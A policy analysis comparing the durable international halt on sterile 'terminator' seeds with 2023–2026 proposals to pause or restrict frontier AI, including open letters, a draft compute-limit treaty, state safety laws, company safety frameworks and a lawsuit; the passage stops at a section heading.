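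But governments that required permits did not necessarily refuse them. By 2005, Shi notes, farmers in 21 countries were growing modified crops on 222 million acres. No government is known to have turned down an application for sterile seed, and at least one was open to receiving them. GMWatch's *Seeds of doubt on terminator*, a news report from 2006, says that Britain's environment ministry had just said it would consider applications for field trials. No application seems to have followed. The permit system explains how a non-binding text could have had practical force, but not why nobody applied.

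### Who would have lost and who would have gained

Seed saving is widespread enough to produce very large opposition to sterile seeds. Lombardo gives an estimate that it accounts for 15 to 20 percent of the world's food supply. Even farmers whom no company would have offered sterile seed had reason to worry about its effect on the supply they relied on. A December 1999 study for the British government, quoted in GMWatch's *Dept for International Development on terminator*, concluded that such technologies meant "a clear loss of options to the poorest segments of society".

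Goeschl and Swanson tried to estimate the loss. They compared 39 years of yields in maize and sorghum, which are mostly hybrids, with yields in six mostly non-hybrid crops. When a new variety put rich countries ahead, about 69 percent of the resulting gap with poorer countries remained a year later in the six other crops, and about 76 percent in maize and sorghum. Improvements spread more slowly when farmers and local breeders could not copy the seed.

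They then assumed that sterility would do to wheat, rice and the other ordinary crops what hybrids had done to maize and sorghum. Innovation would speed up, but its benefits would spread more slowly. They forecast that in 2020 average yields would be about 8 percent lower in developing countries, and more than 10 percent higher in rich countries, than they would otherwise have been. Developing countries would not catch up on average until around 2040. China would be ahead after about ten years, but Tanzania would still be behind after twenty.

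This largely fits the opposition from poorer countries, but China was part of the bloc that opposed case-by-case approval in 2006, even though the forecast had it gaining fairly soon. Some farmers would also have benefited under the forecast, but their gains depended on companies breeding better varieties years later, and they would lose the ability to replant their seed from the first harvest. Sterility itself gave the buyer nothing, so farmers had no reason to campaign for it.

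Brazil's 2005 law is the best evidence that this mattered, because it criminalised GURTs but legalised the herbicide-tolerant soybeans that farmers wanted to grow. If the politicians had mainly feared genetic modification or foreign seed companies, they would have had as much reason to ban the soybeans. Similarly, African governments that had opposed sterile seed resisted a moratorium on gene drives, a technology that might save their citizens from malaria.

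The word "organised" is the weak point, because poor farmers scattered across dozens of countries are usually hard to organise, and small campaign groups did much of the work for them. The harm meant that a campaign would have ready supporters, but it did not guarantee that anyone would take up the cause. It helped that the objection also persuaded people who liked the technology. The National Academies' *Bioconfinement of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, an American scientific review, listed V-GURTs as a possible means of containment but advised against using them in food crops where growers need to save seed.

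### A decision that is hard to change

If the treaty's practice of deciding by consensus preserved paragraph 23, attempts to loosen or tighten the text should both have failed, and the record is consistent with that. Australia and its allies failed to loosen it in 2006. ETC Group's *Terminator* (2007) urged the parties to recommend a complete ban at their next conference, but the parties have never recommended one.

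However, the 2006 dispute is a poor test of the consensus rule, because most governments opposed the new wording and a majority vote would also have defeated it. The rule would matter more if most governments wanted to relax the decision and a minority did not. That could be true now, given the shift in interests that Tsioumani and Rabitz describe, but nobody has tested it.

The rule also protects only the text of a decision, which can remain in place for years without stopping much of the activity it covers. The geoengineering decision has been in place since 2010, and governments have paid for outdoor research during that time.

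### No military use

Governments find it easier to give up a technology if they don't expect a rival to gain power from it. The American government co-owned the patent, but its spokesman described purely commercial aims (ETC Group, 1998). If it had thought sterile seed important to national security, it would probably have funded its own programme rather than leave the work to a cotton company.

Campaigners imagined military uses. Shi describes a "GURT weapon", in which an attacker would hide a lethal gene in another country's crops or animals and later trigger it or threaten to. As far as the public knew, the idea remained theoretical. A country that depended on foreign sterile seed would also be vulnerable to an embargo, but so is any country that depends on imports of essential goods.

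This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested on this case. No government is known to have ever wanted sterile seeds for its security, though a secret programme might have left no trace, so there is no contrasting example to compare with.

### Would anyone have sold it?

A sceptic can make a strong argument that the moratorium was redundant because nobody was going to sell sterile seeds anyway. There was no product in 2000, and the leading companies had already promised not to sell one. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the treaty did not apply, the agriculture department supported the technology, and regulators were approving other modified crops. If the treaty was the main obstacle, field trials should have started there, but nobody is known to have tested sterile seed outdoors.

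The American evidence is a little weaker than it looks. American wheat and soybean growers sell much of their harvest abroad, so a variety that foreign governments refused to admit would have been hard to sell to them. The technology's owners also expected most of the new demand to come from other countries. But the export argument explains little about cotton, Delta and Pine Land's main crop, because exporters mostly ship the fibre, which cannot grow.

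The lobbying of 2005 and 2006 shows that somebody valued having the option of sterile seeds, but not that anyone was about to use them. Defenders of the moratorium point out that Canada told its delegates to block consensus if necessary, which would be odd if the technology had no future. But lobbying takes little effort, and governments and companies had other reasons for it. Several companies still wanted T-GURTs, and Canada and Australia, as large farm exporters, had reason to dislike the precedent of refusing a whole class of modified crops.

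The last two bills that sought to change Brazil's law named the uses they would allow, such as drug crops, so there was some demand for engineered sterility. But these were not the uses that had started the dispute, and the sponsors were trying to relax a criminal law that went well beyond the treaty's advice.

Delta and Pine Land's behaviour is better evidence than either, because the company invested its own money in the technology after the parties adopted the moratorium. Even Pat Mooney, the head of ETC Group, thought sterility was "just too commercially attractive to set aside".

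Whether the moratorium made a difference depends on what companies thought of their chances. ICAC put the average cost of finding a useful gene and bringing it to market at more than $200 million. Suppose a sterility system costs $200 million to develop and would earn $2 billion if it worked and governments approved it. (Apart from the cost, these figures are invented.)

| Chance that it can be made to work | Chance of approval | Expected earnings | Worth $200 million? |
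|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 80 percent, without a moratorium | $400 million | Yes |
| 25 percent | 20 percent, with one | $100 million | No |
| 5 percent | 80 percent, without a moratorium | $80 million | No |
| 5 percent | 20 percent, with one | $20 million | No |

The moratorium stops the project in the first two rows, without any regulator having to refuse an application, and changes nothing in the last two. Either way, an outsider would see no product and no applications. Only the companies' internal estimates could show which case was real, and the companies have not published them.

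The reply to the sceptic therefore shows that somebody wanted the technology, but not that anyone would have sold sterile seed without the moratorium. Until about 2005 the moratorium was probably redundant, since nobody had a product to submit. After that it probably discouraged some investment, but nobody outside the companies can estimate how much.

### What started the halt and what kept it going

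The halt began because campaigners and governments in the global South put pressure on a few large companies, including Monsanto, which was already in trouble over its other products. The seeds were still far from market, so the companies lost little by giving way.

Different causes have kept the halt going. Monsanto's promise has weakened, but the default is still refusal, with no end date, and governments can apply it through a permit system. This reinforces the technical problem, because a company has little reason to pay for good data unless approval is a realistic prospect, and a regulator has no basis for approval without that data. Substitutes for sterile seeds have also improved since 1999 because of the two Supreme Court rulings and the spread of hybrids.

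Opposition played a part in both periods. It died down when nobody was trying to change the rules, but revived in response to attempts to change them in Curitiba and again in Brazil.

### The seven conditions, in order of evidence

1. The product was not ready to sell. Its owners and its opponents agreed on this, and it was true both inside and outside the treaty. The main doubt is how much the halt itself slowed the work.
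2. A large group expected to lose, campaigners organised it, and buyers had little to gain. This opposition helped to defeat identifiable attempts to loosen the rules, and Brazil's treatment of soybeans separates it from a general dislike of modified crops.
3. Sellers already needed government approval. The legal requirement is certain, and ocean fertilisation shows how a halt can fail when people can act without a permit. But no refusal of sterile seed is on record.
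4. Consensus protected the existing text. The practice is well documented, but it has not yet had to withstand a majority that wanted to relax the decision.
5. A few firms with reputations to protect controlled the technology. This explains the promises of 1999 well, but not Delta and Pine Land's failure to sell or the lack of newcomers after 2015.
6. Companies had substitutes. This is convincing for the United States and much less so for the countries where the owners hoped to find new customers.
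7. No state expected a military or strategic advantage. Everything known is consistent with this, but there is no contrasting case to show that it mattered.

The conditions are ordered by the strength of the evidence for them, not by how much each one mattered. The seventh could have been essential, because the other six might not have been enough if a major power had wanted sterile seed for its security.

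The sterile seed case shows that a halt lasted with all seven conditions present to some degree, but not which of them a halt could do without. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and sterile seed is an example of only one. Comparing it with the other technologies brought before the treaty helps a little, but they differ from sterile seed in many ways at once. People also remember this case because the halt lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often similar attempts fail.

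## Proposals to pause frontier AI, 2023–2026

As of December 2026, no international halt on frontier AI is in force. Campaigners, researchers and the head of one leading AI company have called for a halt or a slowdown. They disagree about what should stop and for how long, and few say who would enforce a halt. The governments that met in Nairobi in 2000 did not have to settle enforcement, because many of them already required permits for modified crops.

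### Six months, March 2023

The first call to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

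The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. Laboratories would use it to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The cutoff was hard to apply because OpenAI had not published how much computation went into GPT-4. A rival could not easily tell in advance whether its next model would be more powerful, and outsiders could not have checked. Most governments also had no law written for such a case.

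The letter did not lead to a pause. More than 30,000 people had signed it by September 2023, when the six months ended. Signatories then called for regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

As evidence that society can stop a technology, the institute had listed human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous), but not sterile seed.

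### Building the means to stop

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* building the means to stop frontier AI before deciding whether to use them. They use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let governments monitor frontier AI and restrict it on demand. A "Halt" would be a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers had good reason to think it safe to resume, which might take decades.

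Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but they argue that people who don't should still want the off switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats. This is their most persuasive point, because governments would need to agree on much less.

"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction", a 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a halt with three other paths and rates each on four risks: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and bad values or regimes becoming permanent. It rates a halt low on the first three and medium on the last. It rates continuing roughly as now high for loss of control and misuse, and a race by the American government to dominate AI high on three of the four risks. If countries held each other back by threatening sabotage, only the risk of war would be high.

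These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who already thought a halt was the best course, and they presumably apply to a halt that governments manage to keep. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits, and is "not a complete strategy", since somebody would still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely.

### A prohibition with two conditions, October 2025

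On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter statement, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

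The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Their number passed 50,000 early on and had reached 134,015 by August 2026.

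The statement resembles paragraph 23 of the seed decision. Both make refusal the default, set no end date, and appoint nobody to decide when the conditions are met. Signatories also disagree about what to call the statement, as people did about the seed decision after Nairobi. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

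Unlike paragraph 23, which covers steps an official can recognise (field trials and sales), the 2025 statement covers an outcome, superintelligence, and nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce it. A company could endorse the prohibition in good faith and keep training larger models on the grounds that none of them was superintelligent yet.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to be based on the finding that only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Many of the others may have wanted regulation rather than a ban.

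### A draft treaty, November 2025

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write out a treaty article by article. The treaty would ban work that moves materially towards superintelligence, using the amount of computation as the main test, so that nobody has to recognise superintelligence in advance.

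They count computation in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a million billion billion.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
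| New model, below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about three times the permitted computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they expected that by the time a treaty took effect, better methods would produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

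**Data centres.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above this limit. Big data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely.

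**Chip tracking.** Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and members would give two weeks' notice before moving any. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few firms are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips, which gives them a reason to join.

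Members would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would undermine monitoring. Scher and colleagues regret this but think it unavoidable, and their figures show why. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban on unmonitored chips would be impractical at first. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After four more years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold reduction a year, which would cut the time to twelve days after a single year.

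The treaty would let people go on using existing models, including chatbots. It would place no controls on small training runs, and its technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. The agreement would mainly pause training, and deployment would continue under supervision.

Barnett argues that a pause has to come early because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes any model that could substantially help to build a more harmful one, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. No country could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The permission to keep using existing models therefore depends on none of them having reached that point, and the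 case for it weakens with each stronger release.

The United States and China would run the agreement. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, and each would have a veto. (Under the proposal, Taiwan, whose status China disputes, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.) If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the agreement and tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

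The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it after years of demonstrated success in alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They accept that the political will for their proposal did not exist in 2025, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

### Autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, and in an interview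 he described AI's exponential growth as a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Like Monsanto's 1999 promise, such public commitments restrain companies mostly because companies do not want to be seen breaking them.

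By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to do the same. Their leaving would matter because skilled people are scarce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. But if only the most worried leave, the companies can carry on with fewer people inside arguing for caution.

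After Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Neither step limits which AI systems anyone may train. Within the United States, state laws and the companies' own safety frameworks add some duties, but Congress has not regulated frontier AI. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November say the technology needs regulation.

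Campaigners have also gone to court. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs want a judge in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026) until the companies can address the alleged dangers (Slashdot, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026).

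The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings. They also say the threat forced them to divert resources from other work. They probably included that claim because the law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as such a loss. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

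The suit is the only one of these proposals that would use an existing enforcer, and a judge's order would bind the companies. It is still unlikely to succeed, because a judge would have to accept a general business law as grounds for stopping an industry that the president wants to speed up. The order also would not bind developers in China.

| Proposal | What would stop | For whom | For how long | Who would enforce it |
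|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they failed |
| Off Switch and Halt, May 2025 | Development and deployment of frontier AI | All countries | Possibly decades | Governments, with controls built beforehand |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
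| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Members, who would also press others to comply | Possibly decades | The United States and China, with other members |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | Development and deployment of new models | Five American companies | Until they address the alleged dangers | A California court |

### The case against pausing

Opponents point first to the benefits that a halt would delay or prevent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments negotiating a halt would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. If, to use invented figures, AI would raise a country's growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, a ten-year halt would leave its economy about 18 percent smaller than it could have been. Some medical advances would also come late or not at all.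 Farmers lost nothing comparable by waiting for sterile seed, because the sterility did not benefit them.

Supporters of the 2025 statement answer that specialised AI tools can deliver most of the benefits in health, energy and education without superintelligence. They may be right, but nobody knows how much of the progress would have come from general models. The draft treaty would at least let people keep the models they have, so they would lose only future improvements.

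A country that stops alone also helps its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. President Trump favours rapid development for this reason, and Amodei had argued earlier that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. This is a strong objection to the lawsuit, which would restrain only American companies. It is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, if each can verify that the other is complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust.

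Some of the draft treaty's provisions could also serve a dictator. Governments would gather AI chips into supervised buildings and keep track of researchers, and two governments could veto rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which they consider far worse. That comparison assumes that superintelligence is close and that its owners could control it. Someone who doubts either assumption would be weighing a certain increase in state power against a speculative threat.

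Much therefore depends on the size of the risk, and experts disagree widely about it. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 percent would be intolerable in any other field, which is hard to dispute for anyone who accepts that figure. But whether a halt is worthwhile also depends on whether it would hold. If the risk is 10 percent and a halt has an even chance of lasting long enough to remove it, the halt lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. For a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand, the same halt would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, in exchange for decades of slower progress.

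## What carries over to a pause on AI deployment

A deployment pause would act at the same stages as the seed recommendation, so if the seed case is a precedent for any AI pause, it should be a precedent for this kind. The cases differ, however, because the governments that met in Nairobi could withhold a permit for the seeds, and the seeds had no users.

### A permit to withhold

American officials have nothing similar to withhold, because a developer in the United States can release a frontier model without anyone's approval.

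The nearest federal equivalent is a voluntary test. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

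BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. When the time runs out, the developer may release the model whatever the tests found, and this matters more than the length of the period.

The government finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to the big companies but largely left out open-source developers. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system. That description may be fair for a company that wants federal contracts and can't comfortably decline. But crop regulators had a legal power to refuse, and the order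 gives American officials no such power over AI models.

Three states have gone further than Congress. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

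| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Public report when a model is released | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
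| Company must register | No | Yes, with a fee | Yes, with a fee |
| Licence for each model | No | No | No |

In New York and Illinois, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This registration requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the model can do. New York's specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the fees owed. That is $365,000 a year before fees, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

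The version of New York's frontier AI law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments signed in March 2026 removed this prohibition before it took effect, along with a yearly audit requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a comparable prohibition. Its successor, SB 53, was "very light-touch", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under either prohibition, developers would have judged the risk themselves instead of applying for a permit, and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed.

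The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also makes release the default. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need approval to launch. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it needs grounds. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission got access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, by agreement with the company.

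China comes closest to requiring a permit. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, it can't launch until they accept the registration. The assessment mainly covers forbidden content, especially political content, and the measures exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. Still, officials could pause public releases by no longer accepting registrations, much as a crop regulator could stop issuing permits.

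American law could create the missing power. Under voluntary agreements, major developers already let a federal centre test their models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI has called for making such tests mandatory for the most powerful models. If the law also forbade release until a model passed, the test would be a permit.

The politics are harder. WilmerHale, another law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, but it counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats, too few to override a veto (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). States could act without Congress. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers could give up those states to avoid a permit rule that all three adopted. But the White House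 has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and a permit rule would give it a stronger reason to do so.

### A billion users

No farmer lost a seed he was already planting when the parties adopted paragraph 23, but a pause that withdrew existing AI models would take something away from the more than a billion people who use AI.

Governments can pause the deployment of an AI product for a short time. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority used a general privacy law, so a regulator doesn't always need a special AI statute to take a product offline. But the order was about a fixable legal defect, and it covered one product in one country.

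Users also resist losing a model even when they get a newer one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days.

Withholding the next model is the closer parallel to sterile seed because nobody depends on the model yet, but it is still much more expensive for the company. Monsanto gave up sales that were at least five years away and might never have come. To use invented figures, if the seed had a one-in-four chance of working and Monsanto discounted future income by 10 percent a year, each dollar of those sales was worth about 16 cents in 1999. A developer with a finished model has already paid for the training and could start selling right away, so it gives up nearly the whole dollar and may also lose customers if a rival doesn't wait.

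Buyers' interests also differ, since a better model is useful to its buyer from the first day. AI has many opponents, and WilmerHale notes that candidates from both parties campaigned in 2026 on job losses, children's safety and electricity bills. But many voters with these worries use AI themselves, which makes them less reliable supporters of a pause than farmers who had no use for sterile seed.

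### Promises with conditions

Monsanto's 1999 promise not to sell sterile seed was unconditional, whereas AI developers have mostly made conditional promises, in documents they call safety frameworks. Under these frameworks, a developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and says which safeguards it will have in place before it releases or continues developing a model that has it.

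These promises are broader in one respect than Monsanto's, which did not restrict research. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. But a developer usually writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides when to revise its framework.

AI companies' safety promises have weakened as their models have improved. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place, Time magazine reported. It argued that stopping alone while competitors carried on would help nobody. That may be right, but it means Anthropic abandoned the promise in the situation it was written for.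 Monsanto also narrowed its promise to food crops after about six years, even though it never had a working product to sell.

The state laws give developers' promises legal force, which Monsanto's letter lacked. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximum fines, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that Illinois's auditors will check each company against its own standards. So a company that writes "we will not release a model that fails this test" in its framework takes on a legal duty, but it can remove that duty by rewriting the framework and publishing the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

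Enforcement may also lead companies to promise less. WilmerHale advises them to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". This is sensible legal advice, but if companies follow it, a pause could be harder to achieve through voluntary commitments.

Developers have sometimes held models back anyway. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos to only about 50 organisations in April 2026 and widened access to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq. In November it announced two versions of a single underlying model. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, while Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards, is available to everyone.

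These were staged releases, not halts. Seven months after the first restricted launch, the public could use a newer model from the same line. The delay was still useful because organisations with early access could look for flaws in their software before attackers had the same tool. The equivalent for terminator seeds would have been supervised field trials followed by sale, which is roughly what Canada wanted in 2005.

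### Pausing together

A developer that fears losing customers might be willing to pause if its rivals paused too. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They resume once they have studied the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

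The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between the developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. Competition law is a serious obstacle to the contract. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to keep products off the market are restricting supply. Good motives may not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from unsafe buildings.

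A short pause to fix a demonstrated danger might fare better in court, since courts allow companies to set safety standards together, but cautious lawyers wouldn't want their company to be the test case. The seed companies avoided this legal risk because each made its promise separately, about a product that none of them sold.

Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. A law that required every developer to pause after a failed test would be simpler, because companies that obey a statute haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Delta and Pine Land promised nothing, but it did little damage to the seed halt because it had no Terminator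 seeds to sell, whereas an AI developer in that position would have a working product.

### Use without release, and release without recall

A halt on sales was enough to prevent nearly all the harm that sterile seed could do, but a frontier model can cause harm even if it is never released to customers.

All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company's own use doesn't count. Large developers must still send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, and their frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally". But these duties are only to assess and report, and the summaries are confidential. SB 1047 would have gone further, since its prohibition applied to a developer's own use of a model as well as to its release.

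Once a model's weights are published, no government can recall every copy. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week.

A sterile variety would have been unusually easy to recall. Once the company stopped selling it, the variety would have disappeared from farms within a season or so, because the last crop would have produced no viable seed. Published model weights are harder to recall because they can be copied indefinitely at almost no cost. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model like Fable can't rely on its restrictions.

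Barnett and Scher expect developers to publish the weights of highly capable models unless governments intervene. They think this would greatly increase the danger from terrorists, because some weapons are easier to build than to defend against. If they are right, a pause on release has to begin before the weights are published. Governments could still put pressure on companies that host a published model for others, and WilmerHale expects Congress to look at the hosting of Chinese open-weight models. Such pressure would inconvenience ordinary users more than a determined group that can run the model on its own machines.

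### A rule against public release, worked through

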